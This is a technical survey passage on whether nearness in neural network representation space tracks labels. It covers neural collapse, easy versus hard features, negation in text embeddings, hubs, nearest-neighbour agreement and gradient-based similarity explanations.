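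In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) followed much the same recipe with ResNets on five of the datasets. The table gives their results for test images. "Early" means when training accuracy reached 99.5%, and "late" means the end of training.

| Dataset | Disagreement in penultimate layer, early | Disagreement in penultimate layer, late | Disagreement in first block, late | Test accuracy, late |
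|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22% | 0.01% | 15.57% | 99.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.30% | 0.11% | 26.44% | 93.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.61% | 0.37% | 52.88% | 80.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.76% | 5.23% | 76.62% | 53.31% |
| STL-10 | 0.10% | 0.40% | 59.84% | 54.11% |

When the network first fitted its CIFAR-100 training data, it gave nearly one in five test images a label other than that of the nearest class mean. Further training cut this to about one in twenty. On the easier datasets the rate was already low, and on STL-10 it rose slightly.

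Collapse brings distance into line with the *predicted* label, so when the network misclassifies an image, the image's representation is usually near the mean of the wrong class. On STL-10 the network misclassified about 46% of the test images (last column) but disagreed with the nearest-mean rule on only 0.4%, so at least 45% of the images were nearest to the mean of a class other than their annotated one. For CIFAR-100 the same subtraction gives at least 41%.

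Many networks never reach this stage because people often stop training before the training error reaches zero. The benefit of continuing is modest. Across the 21 pairings of network and dataset in Papyan and colleagues' study, the median gain in test accuracy after zero training error was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, the VGG network improved from 47.3% to 50.1%, but the DenseNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

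The training algorithm may also matter. Papyan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent throughout, and *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that the choice of algorithm affects whether collapse appears.

### New cases do not collapse

Test images do not sit on the class means as training images do, even though disagreement on them is low. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) distinguishes two versions of collapse on test data. In the strong version, test cases gather at the mean of their own class. In the weak version, they gather at a fixed set of points, which need not be the class means. In the paper's experiments, training data collapsed in many settings, but test data did not collapse in either sense. With larger training sets, the test data came closer to collapse, while the training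 data ended up further from it.

Strong test collapse is unlikely in a network that makes mistakes. If all test cases of a class had the same representation, they would all get the same label, so the network would label the entire class either correctly or incorrectly. A network with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably doesn't make its errors that way.

Test cases keep a looser form of the structure. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, measured the distance from each test image to every class mean in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They first scaled the representations to length 1, and they whitened the distance using only the variation within classes. Typically one mean was much closer than the rest, and the others were about equally far away. Images from unrelated datasets had a less distinct nearest mean. Kim and Yoon remark that perfect collapse is rare in practice.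 In their analysis, they assume that the class means form an exact simplex, but they allow each case to lie anywhere within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ of its class mean, with $\varepsilon$ smaller than half the distance between two means.

These assumptions guarantee that every case is nearest to its own class mean, but not that it is closer to every case of its own class than to any case of another. Two cases of the same class can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, while cases of two classes whose means are $K$ apart can be as close as $K - 2\varepsilon$. The stronger property is guaranteed only if $\varepsilon$ is less than a quarter of $K$.

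### Large models

A full simplex of $C$ points needs at least $C - 1$ coordinates. Kim and Yoon point out that ViT-B, with 768 numbers in its penultimate layer, is too small for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Language models fall much further short. If each of Qwen-3's 151,936 tokens is a class, a simplex would need 151,935 coordinates, but such models have a few thousand.

The assumption that the training error can reach zero also fails for language, because the same opening words occur in many training texts and continue in different ways. A network that outputs only the most likely token must get some of these continuations wrong. Gathering all contexts with the same next token at one point would not help either. Two contexts may both continue with "the" in the training data, although "a" was a likely alternative in only one of them. If they had the same representation, the model would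 have to give "a" the same probability in both.

The theory has nevertheless moved towards modern architectures. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) argues that collapse is optimal both in ResNets and in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A global optimum is the arrangement with the lowest training loss, including the penalty on large weights. Training may stop well short of this optimum, and the optimum doesn't determine where new cases will lie.

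### Earlier layers

The results so far are for the penultimate layer. In the first block of the ResNets in the table, the label of the nearest class mean differed from the network's label on 16% to 77% of test images, and the long final phase of training barely changed these rates. Ben-Shaul and Dekel conjectured that this disagreement falls from each layer to the next, and at every layer with further training. Their table fits the first part of the conjecture well but contains exceptions to the second, such as the fourth block on CIFAR-10, where disagreement rose from 9.2% to 10.2% with further training.

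The largest proportional drop in disagreement on CIFAR-10, from 10.2% to 0.4%, comes right after that block, at the ResNet's pooling step. Before pooling, two photographs of the same animal in different corners of the frame can be far apart because the same features appear in different places. Pooling removes those differences by averaging each feature over the positions in the image. It has no learned weights, so a fixed step that discards information irrelevant to the label can be enough to align distance with the label.

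Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, compared the layers of networks trained with squared error, using only training images. The nearest-mean rule matched the network's labels from fairly shallow layers on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. Within-class spread shrank mostly in the early layers, while the angles between class means kept widening up to the last layer. On CIFAR-100, however, the spread did not clearly fall over training. Because the measurements covered only training images, the mismatch rates of zero do not show how often the rule and the network would disagree on new images.

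### Images altered to change the label

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether collapsed classes withstand small changes to the input. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the training images in each class had collapsed to nearly the same representation. They then changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, using the network's gradients to find the change that most increased the loss. Random noise of comparable size hardly affected the collapse, but the targeted changes reduced accuracy to zero.

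The altered images moved into the wrong class's cluster rather than the empty space between classes, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". For each wrong label, they averaged the representations of the altered images that received it. Measured from the overall mean, each average pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the wrong class, and only the lengths differed noticeably. An altered photograph of a cat labelled "dog" has a representation near the dogs, so its label and its neighbours both wrongly indicate a dog.

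At early layers, the representations of the altered images were still close to those of the originals. A nearest-mean rule applied at those layers classified about 40% of the altered images correctly, while the full network misclassified all of them. But 40% is low, and the rule is much less accurate than the full network on unaltered images.

When Su and colleagues trained networks on altered images, the original and altered training images collapsed around the same class means, with more spread among the altered ones. Another method, TRADES, trains on the original images and adds a penalty, based on KL divergence, for changing the output when an image is altered. Networks trained this way had about ten times as much within-class spread and formed no simplex. Training still drove both parts of their loss towards zero, so a network can fit its training data without collapse.

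### When mixed classes help

Frosst and colleagues approached the question from single cases instead of class means. Their measure of how mixed the classes are, the soft nearest neighbour loss, extends a 2007 proposal by Salakhutdinov and Hinton. For one case it is

$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / T}},$$

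and the loss for a batch is the average over its cases. Imagine drawing one of the other cases at random, with closer cases more likely. The fraction is the probability that the drawn case has the same label. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours close cases.

If the new case in the five-case example is counted as an A, its loss is 9.2 at temperature $T = 1$, because almost all the weight falls on the two nearby B cases. At $T = 100$ the distances hardly matter, and the loss is 0.58, close to the 0.51 it would be if all five cases, three of which are A, had equal weight. Frosst and colleagues use the temperature that gives the lowest loss, so it does not have to be chosen by hand.

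A low value means low entanglement, but not necessarily collapse. Suppose class A has two equally large, tight clusters at $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, and class B has one at $(4, -1)$. Every case's nearest neighbour shares its label, so entanglement is very low. But A's mean is $(5, 0)$, so the cases at $(0, 0)$ are closer to B's mean (a distance of 4.12) than to their own (a distance of 5). A linear read-out that uses only the second coordinate would still classify every case correctly.

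Frosst and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy while also rewarding them for mixing the classes in their hidden layers. This improved classification, although one might expect keeping the classes apart to help. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST, over four runs each, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 over 100 runs. An automatic search over 64 runs on CIFAR-10, which could reward either mixing or separation, also settled on mixing.

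These gains are small, and other common methods against overfitting, which these networks did not use, might provide the same benefit. Frosst and colleagues suggest that mixing makes the hidden layers represent features that several classes share, such as a texture or a shape, instead of sorting the training images by class too soon. On SVHN, the mixed networks did begin to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the unmixed ones.

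Hidden layers can stay mixed even when classes collapse at the end, because cross-entropy acts directly only on the last representation. An earlier layer can leave two classes side by side as long as the remaining layers can separate them, as the five doublings did earlier. A network that Frosst and colleagues trained on altered MNIST images shows both tendencies. Its second layer was more mixed than an ordinary network's (1.97 against 0.75), while its last hidden layer was less mixed (0.46 against 1.75). These values come from one batch of 128 test images at a fixed temperature.

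Ben-Shaul and Dekel tried the reverse, adding a penalty on the distance between each case and its class mean. They too report higher accuracy, from 53.3% to 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.1% to 56.7% on STL-10, though they tuned the penalty on the test data, which probably inflated these results. On CIFAR-10, the best setting applied the penalty only from the pooled layer onwards, which doesn't conflict with mixing classes in earlier layers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it applied the penalty from the first block, where Frosst and colleagues had gained from mixing, and accuracy still rose, though by less than 0.1 points. A network can apparently reach good accuracy whether or not a case's neighbours in the early layers share its label.

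## Features that dominate distance without deciding the label

The networks in the last section learned one label per case, so training could shrink every difference that the label did not depend on. Many networks have to learn several things about each case, so their representations retain several features. The feature that contributes most to distance may be irrelevant to the label in question.

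### An easy and a hard feature

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives a controlled example. A small four-layer network takes a list of 32 zeros and ones and gives two yes-or-no answers about it. The easy answer is the value of one input. The hard answer depends on four other inputs and is "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. The two answers are statistically independent, and the read-out computes both from the same penultimate layer.

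By the end of training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new cases. Lampinen and colleagues then predicted each case's representation from one answer alone and measured how much of the variance this explained:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h_f \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \mu_G \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mu_G$ is the overall mean, and $\hat h_f$ is the average representation of cases with the same value of feature $f$. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports shares of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

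In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the cases form two clusters, one for each easy answer, and the hard answer has no visible effect. In the 2024 experiments, a network restricted to those two directions still got every easy answer right, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance. It needed at least four directions to do better.

The 5% still determines the hard answer. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average representations of "yes" and "no" cases, then added multiples of it to the network's representations or subtracted them. Pushing representations along the hard feature's difference flipped every hard answer and changed easy answers only when the push was extremely large. Pushing along the easy feature's difference flipped only the easy answers, but the push had to be much larger.

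### Learning order and alternative codes

Easy features account for more of the variance in a network's representations than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. To test the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature until it had fully learned it, and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

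The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that don't have the same geometry. A smaller version of the hard feature is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs $X$ and $Y$ is 1. One network might compute "at least one" and "not both", while another computes "only $X$" and "only $Y$":

| $X, Y$ | XOR | "At least one", "not both" | "Only $X$", "only $Y$" |
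|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | false | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | true | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | true | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | false | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

A linear read-out computes XOR correctly from either code by adding the two numbers and comparing the sum with a threshold. But the first code puts the two true cases at the same point and the two false cases 1.41 apart. In the second code, the true cases are 1.41 apart and each is only 1 away from the point shared by the false cases, so its nearest neighbour has the opposite label.

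The four inputs behind the hard feature can form 16 patterns. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 patterns explained together, which covers any code that depends only on those inputs. When both features were trained together, a large gap between them remained. When the hard feature was trained first and all the patterns were counted, the gap vanished. The added variance does not make neighbours a more reliable guide to the hard answer, because much of it separates cases that share that answer. For any given pattern, seven of the other 15 have the same answer and eight have the opposite one.

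Features present in 10% of the cases also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference may come from how variance is calculated. If the averages of the "yes" and "no" cases are a fixed distance apart, the variance between the two groups is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" cases. At 10%, this variance is 36% of what it is at 50%, even though the distance between the averages is the same.

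The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. Networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature. For pictures of single objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour first. The tenfold gap was therefore found in one kind of small network, and other networks may have a smaller or reversed gap.

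### A tenfold difference in squared distance

The shares of variance imply a rough rule for distances. Suppose a feature splits the cases evenly, and let $\Delta_f$ be the vector from the average "no" case to the average "yes" case. Each average is $\lVert \Delta_f \rVert / 2$ from the overall mean, so the feature accounts for a variance of $\lVert \Delta_f \rVert^2 / 4$.

Now take an idealised network with a total variance of 1, of which the easy feature explains exactly 50% and the hard one 5%. Then

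$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{easy}} \rVert^2 = 4 \times 0.5 = 2, \qquad \lVert \Delta_{\text{hard}} \rVert^2 = 4 \times 0.05 = 0.2.$$

If the two vectors are at right angles, a difference in the easy answer adds ten times as much squared distance as a difference in the hard answer. If the other 45% of the variance is also unrelated to either feature, it adds 0.9 to the squared distance on average, because the average squared distance between two random cases is twice their variance.

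| Answers on which two cases differ | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 |
| Hard only | 1.1 |
| Easy only | 2.9 |
| Both | 3.1 |

A case's nearest neighbours will mostly share its easy answer. But a stored case with the other hard answer will be nearer than one with the same hard answer if the rest of its representation is just 0.2 closer in squared distance. So if the label is the hard answer, the neighbours can look alike for a reason unrelated to it. How often their labels differ depends on how much the remaining 0.9 of squared distance varies from pair to pair, which the two percentages do not determine.

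The same figures are also consistent with the push experiment. The averages for the two answers are about 0.45 apart for the hard feature and about 1.41 apart for the easy one, so moving a case from one average to the other takes a push about a third as long for the hard feature.

### Networks trained for one label and for many

These results are compatible with neural collapse. The easy feature remains in the representation because the experiment trains the network to output it. If a network were trained only on the hard answer, the easy feature would vary within each class, and training to full collapse would remove that variation.

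Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue more generally that two networks can contain the same information about a label and still differ, because each may discard different features irrelevant to the label. They also prove that if two representations contain the same information about a detailed task, they also contain the same information about any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. Containing the same information about the coarser task does not guarantee that they contain the same information about the detailed one.

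Pretrained encoders and language models learn tasks that require many kinds of information. Predicting the next token well, for example, requires information about topic, grammar and tone. People often freeze such a model and train a new read-out for a single label, such as whether a product review is favourable. Training the read-out doesn't change the representations, so differences irrelevant to the new label stay as large as they were. Two reviews of the same kettle could therefore be close together in representation space even though one praises it and the other complains.

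A dominant feature can still influence labels that people add later. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on cases where only one feature predicted the label. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both had been weak predictors, but much more on the easy one when both had been strong predictors.

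### Sentences and their negations

Text embeddings are vectors that represent a whole sentence or document, and search systems compare them by cosine similarity. A sentence and its negation have the same topic and nearly the same words, but a fact-checking classifier should give them opposite labels.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, a headline about a polar bear study that may boost the fight against obesity. People rated the two original headlines as almost identical in meaning. The last column of the table shows how often a sentence was closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in a larger test on pairs of close paraphrases, where a program had negated one sentence of each pair.

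| Embedding model | Cosine with paraphrase | Cosine with negation | Negation closer, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 | 20.7% |
| gte-large | 0.86 | 0.95 | 25.5% |
| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 | 24.9% |
| bge-large | 0.89 | 0.94 | 20.2% |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 | 27.5% |
| e5-large | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.3% |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 23.6% |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 | 16.4% |

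On average, the negation was closer than the paraphrase in about 23% of cases. For looser paraphrases, which people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negation was closer in about 52%.

Comparing a negated sentence with a paraphrase does not by itself show that these models ignore the word "not", because the negated sentence keeps almost all the original words while the paraphrase replaces many of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a small single-author preprint, separates the effect of changing the meaning from the effect of changing the words, using 80 pairs of texts and nine configurations of embedding models. Short edits that reversed an instruction moved the embedding less than full rewordings that preserved it in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When the reversed and faithful versions shared about equally many words with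 the original, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Cosine similarity in these tests mostly tracked shared wording. In every configuration, it scored between 0.975 and 1 at ranking pairs with similar wording above pairs with different wording, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.44 and 0.815 at ranking pairs with the same meaning above pairs with opposite meanings. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only ten pairs for each combination of task, wording and meaning.

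A result from Cao also suggests that embeddings contain negation but give it little weight. Cao left the models unchanged and gave each coordinate its own weight, as the diagonal matrix $D$ did earlier. This re-weighting can only amplify information that is already there. On a harder benchmark that combines negations with antonyms and has three options per question, weights learned from only 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7%.

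*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" in models that match images with text. The difference was 31% as long as the embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the differences. Two vectors of equal length that differ by 31% of that length have a cosine of about 0.95, by the earlier formula.

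A read-out aligned with that direction could easily detect the negation, even though the two phrases are almost the same by cosine similarity. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead changes the representations themselves by further training the embedding model on examples of negation and hedging.

### Dominant directions and word frequency

Cosine similarity gives large coordinates more influence than small ones. Suppose a vector has one coordinate equal to 10 or −10 and a hundred others equal to 1 or −1. Its squared length is 200, half of it from the first coordinate. Two such vectors that match on the first coordinate but only half the others have a cosine of $100/200 = 0.5$. Two that differ on the first coordinate but match on all hundred others have a cosine of 0. A read-out with zero weight on the first coordinate would give the second pair identical scores.

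A large component shared by all vectors makes the cosine between any two of them high. If every vector consists of the same component of length 3 plus an individual part of length 1, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, any two vectors have a cosine of $9/10$. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) cites earlier measurements and describes transformer embeddings as bunched in narrow regions of their space. Cao's results fit this description, since sentence pairs that people had rated at most 0.2 for similarity had cosines between 0.6 and 1 in the E5 models. A cosine of 0.9 from such a model therefore does not by itself show that two texts are alike.

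Subtracting the mean vector removes a shared component, and whitening also shrinks the most variable directions, but neither uses the label. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, discarding the most variable directions harmed the easy answers more than the hard ones.

How often a word occurs in the training text can also distort cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, an early transformer language model, on about 5,400 pairs of sentences that use the same word, where experts had marked whether the word meant the same thing in both. The study counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. Among the most frequent tenth of words, the experts had marked 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% passed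 the threshold.

Frequent words often have many senses, but the effect remained after Zhou and colleagues accounted for the number of senses. They also collected ten uses of each of 39,621 words and found that the representations of frequent words were more spread out, so two uses of a common word can have a low cosine similarity even when they mean the same thing. Correcting for frequency barely helped on a second dataset, where adding it to a linear prediction of human similarity ratings raised the variance explained from 44.3% to 44.6%.

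### Hubs

Some stored cases are near neighbours of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how often each case $x$ appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other cases, written $N_k(x)$. The average of $N_k(x)$ is always $k$. Among 10,000 random points with three coordinates, most had counts close to $k$. With 100 coordinates, a few points, called hubs, had very high counts, and many had counts near zero.

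The expansion used earlier for class means shows why. With positions measured from the mean of the data, the squared distance from a new case $y$ to a stored case $x$ is

$$\lVert y - x \rVert^2 = \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\, x \cdot y + \lVert x \rVert^2.$$

As before, only the last two terms affect the order. The last term does not depend on $y$, so a stored case close to the mean has an advantage in every list of neighbours. This advantage matters less with few coordinates, because some stored case nearly always points in almost the same direction as $y$ and the middle term outweighs it. It matters more with many coordinates, because random vectors are then almost perpendicular and the middle term is small compared with its possible range. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, Radovanović and colleagues prove that the advantage in average distance that a point near the mean has over a typical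 point grows as coordinates are added. Cosine distance produced no hubs in such data, as expected, because it ignores $\lVert x \rVert$. Real data usually form several clusters, and the hubs then lie near the cluster centres.

Neural networks' representations have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) measured them for several image encoders. Hubs were weakest for DINOv2, an encoder that outputs 1,024 numbers, on ImageNet. Even there, the most popular 1% of images appeared among other images' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images never appeared. The top 1% therefore fill a little over 4% of the places in these lists, so in this case hubs could directly account for only a small share of mismatched neighbours. For text, *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found hubs in word and document embeddings,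 and lists eleven methods for reducing them.

Radovanović and colleagues also counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours had a different label from the point. They did this in 50 datasets of measurements or word counts, not neural network representations. The share of mismatches ranged from 1.4% for one set of handwritten digits to 80% for a set of shellfish measurements with 29 classes. It was 40% for film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, where choosing neighbours at random would give about 50%.

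Across the datasets, the share of mismatches correlated strongly (0.85) with how often cases in the same cluster belonged to different classes, but hardly at all (0.03) with intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to preserve the distances. Higher intrinsic dimension instead tended to concentrate the mismatches on the hubs, the cases that most often appear as neighbours of others. In the film reviews, how often a case was a neighbour had a correlation of 0.79 with how often it was a mismatched neighbour. Someone who looks up neighbours for many reviews would therefore keep seeing some of the same misleading ones.

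### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment about homomorphic encryption to show how poorly distances between representations can reflect the computation being performed. Homomorphic encryption scrambles data in a way that lets a computer calculate with it while it stays scrambled. Unscrambling the result gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation.

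Suppose a classifier runs on encrypted data. After decryption, its logits and labels are the same as they would be without encryption, but no one can tell how alike two cases are from the distance between their encrypted representations. Many encryption schemes also mix in fresh random numbers, so two encrypted copies of the same photograph look unrelated. Whitened distance can undo any change of coordinates by an invertible matrix, but it cannot undo encryption. Only someone with the key could recover the original distances.

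A network is not expected to learn encryption from labelled photographs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits push trained networks towards simpler representations. This would fit the CKA results, which showed agreement between separately trained networks.

But that agreement may come mostly from the easy features. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same hard features sometimes looked less alike than a network trained on hard features and one trained on easy features. They leave open whether networks agree because easy features dominate all of them or because efficiency and training allow only a few kinds of representation. Under either explanation, real networks differ greatly from the encrypted one, because the easy features that dominate their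 distances do affect their outputs.

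## How often the most similar case has a different label

In some networks, the training case nearest to a test case at the last hidden layer almost always has the label the network predicts, but in others it has a different label for about a quarter of test cases. Most of these published measurements date from 2018 to 2021 and come from small networks.

### Agreement from the first layer to the last

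Yadav and Chaudhuri took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from every class. For each test image, they found the training image with the highest cosine similarity at each of several layers and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction for the test image. The table gives the share that matched.

| Layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.962 | 0.328 |
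| End of the convolutional layers | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| Next to last | 0.997 | 0.877 |
| Last | 0.998 | 0.881 |

Training images picked at random would have the same label about 0.1 of the time. At the last layer, the two labels differed for 2 of the 1,000 MNIST images and 119 of the CIFAR-10 images. At this sample size, the CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain by about two percentage points, so the difference between the last two layers is not reliable.

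The last layer in each network is a linear step, so these mismatches probably occur in the logits themselves.

### Votes among thirty neighbours

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, found much closer agreement. They compared the network's prediction with the most common label among the 30 nearest training images at the last hidden layer, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For a Wide-ResNet, a 28-layer image classifier, the two labels matched on 99.98% of MNIST test images, 99.71% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.1% of CIFAR-100 images. Each test set has 10,000 images, so about 2, 29 and 190 images were mismatched.

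Agreement was lower when the network was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the neighbours' label matched the prediction for 99.9% of correctly classified images and 96.5% of misclassified ones. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply that the network misclassified about 6% of the images and that these images accounted for roughly two thirds of the mismatches. In LeNet, a smaller and older network, the neighbours' label matched only about 80% of the wrong predictions. Agreement was weaker still in a network with a single hidden layer, except on correctly classified MNIST images.

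A deep network's read-out does not look up stored cases, and neural collapse would make its predictions agree with those of a nearest-neighbour search in its learned space without any search taking place. This agreement therefore does not establish Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that the network bases its predictions on such a search.

Cohen and colleagues also trained the Wide-ResNet on labels assigned at random. It memorised nearly all of them, but its accuracy on test images stayed at chance because the labels were unrelated to the images. Its predictions for test images still increasingly matched the neighbours' labels as training went on, so a prediction can agree with its neighbours' labels even when both are wrong.

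Both studies used Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10, but Cohen and colleagues found mismatches on 0.3% of images and Yadav and Chaudhuri on 12%. Cohen and colleagues took a vote among 30 neighbours, which can outvote a single nearest image with a different label, but they report that the number of neighbours made little difference. Network depth may matter more, since Yadav and Chaudhuri's networks had only 10 layers and Cohen and colleagues found closer agreement in deeper networks. Yadav and Chaudhuri may also have stopped training too early. When they retrained the network from scratch without a test image's nearest neighbour, the loss on that image fell in about 70% of cases, although leaving out a helpful image should raise it.

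### The identical class test

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) require that a similar training case used to explain a prediction at least have the predicted label. In their identical class test, a similarity measure passes on a test case if the training case it ranks as most similar has that label. A measure would fail if, for example, it ranked a photograph of a dog as most similar to an image that the network labelled "cat".

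They used six datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, questions sorted by type (TREC), news articles sorted by topic (AGNews), and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). For each dataset, they trained models on part of the data and tested 500 cases, repeating this ten times. In the last hidden layer, the average pass rate was 0.880 for Euclidean distance, 0.888 for cosine similarity and 0.579 for the dot product.

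The table gives the results for each network. The last column shows how often the ten nearest training cases by cosine similarity all had the predicted label.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Cosine, raw input | Cosine, last hidden layer | Dot product, last hidden layer | All ten nearest, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
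| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| TREC, recurrent | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| AGNews, recurrent | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Vehicle, three-layer | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Segment, three-layer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows show how much the rate depends on the network. MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million parameters, passed almost every time, while the small convolutional network, which has 12,000, failed on 22% of test images. The other networks are also tiny, with about 1,000 to 27,000 parameters.

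A high pass rate doesn't always reflect what a network has learned. On MNIST and Segment, comparing the raw inputs alone gave pass rates above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, comparing pixels gave only about 0.3, so most of the agreement there comes from the network's layers.

Mismatches become much more common when the comparison includes more than one neighbour. In the small CIFAR-10 network, two thirds of the test images had at least one training image with a different label among their ten nearest. On the Vehicle data, 78% of the test cases did.

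### Why dot products pick the wrong case

The dot product of a new case $u$ with a training case $v$ is $\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(u,v)$. The length of $u$ is the same in every comparison, so the ranking depends on the length of $v$ times the cosine. A very long training vector can rank first even if it points in a quite different direction from $u$. For example, a training case of the right class with length 5 and a cosine of 0.95 scores 4.75, but a case of another class with length 30 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 6.

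Hanawa and colleagues saw this effect in the small CIFAR-10 network when they compared gradients (explained in the next part). A few training images had extremely long gradient vectors, and the measures based on dot products selected only those images, regardless of the test image's class. These images resemble the hubs described in the previous section.

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the score expected from random choice as 1 divided by the number of classes, if the classes are the same size. This is 0.25 for Vehicle, which has four classes, and 0.14 for Segment, which has seven. The dot product scored 0.26 and 0.17, barely better than chance. On the two text datasets it scored slightly higher than cosine, which suggests that long vectors do not always lower its score.

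### Gradient similarity

Gradient similarity compares the parameter changes that training on each of two cases would cause. Write $g(x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss $-\ln p_y$ with respect to all the parameters $\theta$:

$$g(x, y) = \nabla_\theta \left(-\ln p_y(x)\right), \qquad \text{similarity} = \cos\!\big(g(x,y),\; g(x',y')\big).$$

For a training case, $y$ is the annotated label. A new case has no annotation, so Hanawa and colleagues use the network's predicted label. The cosine of gradients had an average pass rate of 0.996 on the identical class test, the highest of the 14 measures they tried. They recommend it for explaining predictions.

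The formula shows why the score is so high. Hanawa and colleagues work it out for logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. The same algebra applies to a deeper network's read-out if $h$ takes the place of the input. The gradient with respect to $w_c$ is $r_c h$, where the residual

$$r_c = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]$$

is the probability of class $c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the label. The cosine of the two gradients then splits into two factors:

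$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(h, h').$$

The first factor, $\cos(r,r')$, depends on the labels, and the second is the ordinary cosine similarity of the representations. In each residual, the entry for the case's own label is negative and the others are positive, so the residuals of two cases with the same label have a cosine of zero or more. With two classes, $\cos(r,r')$ is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ.

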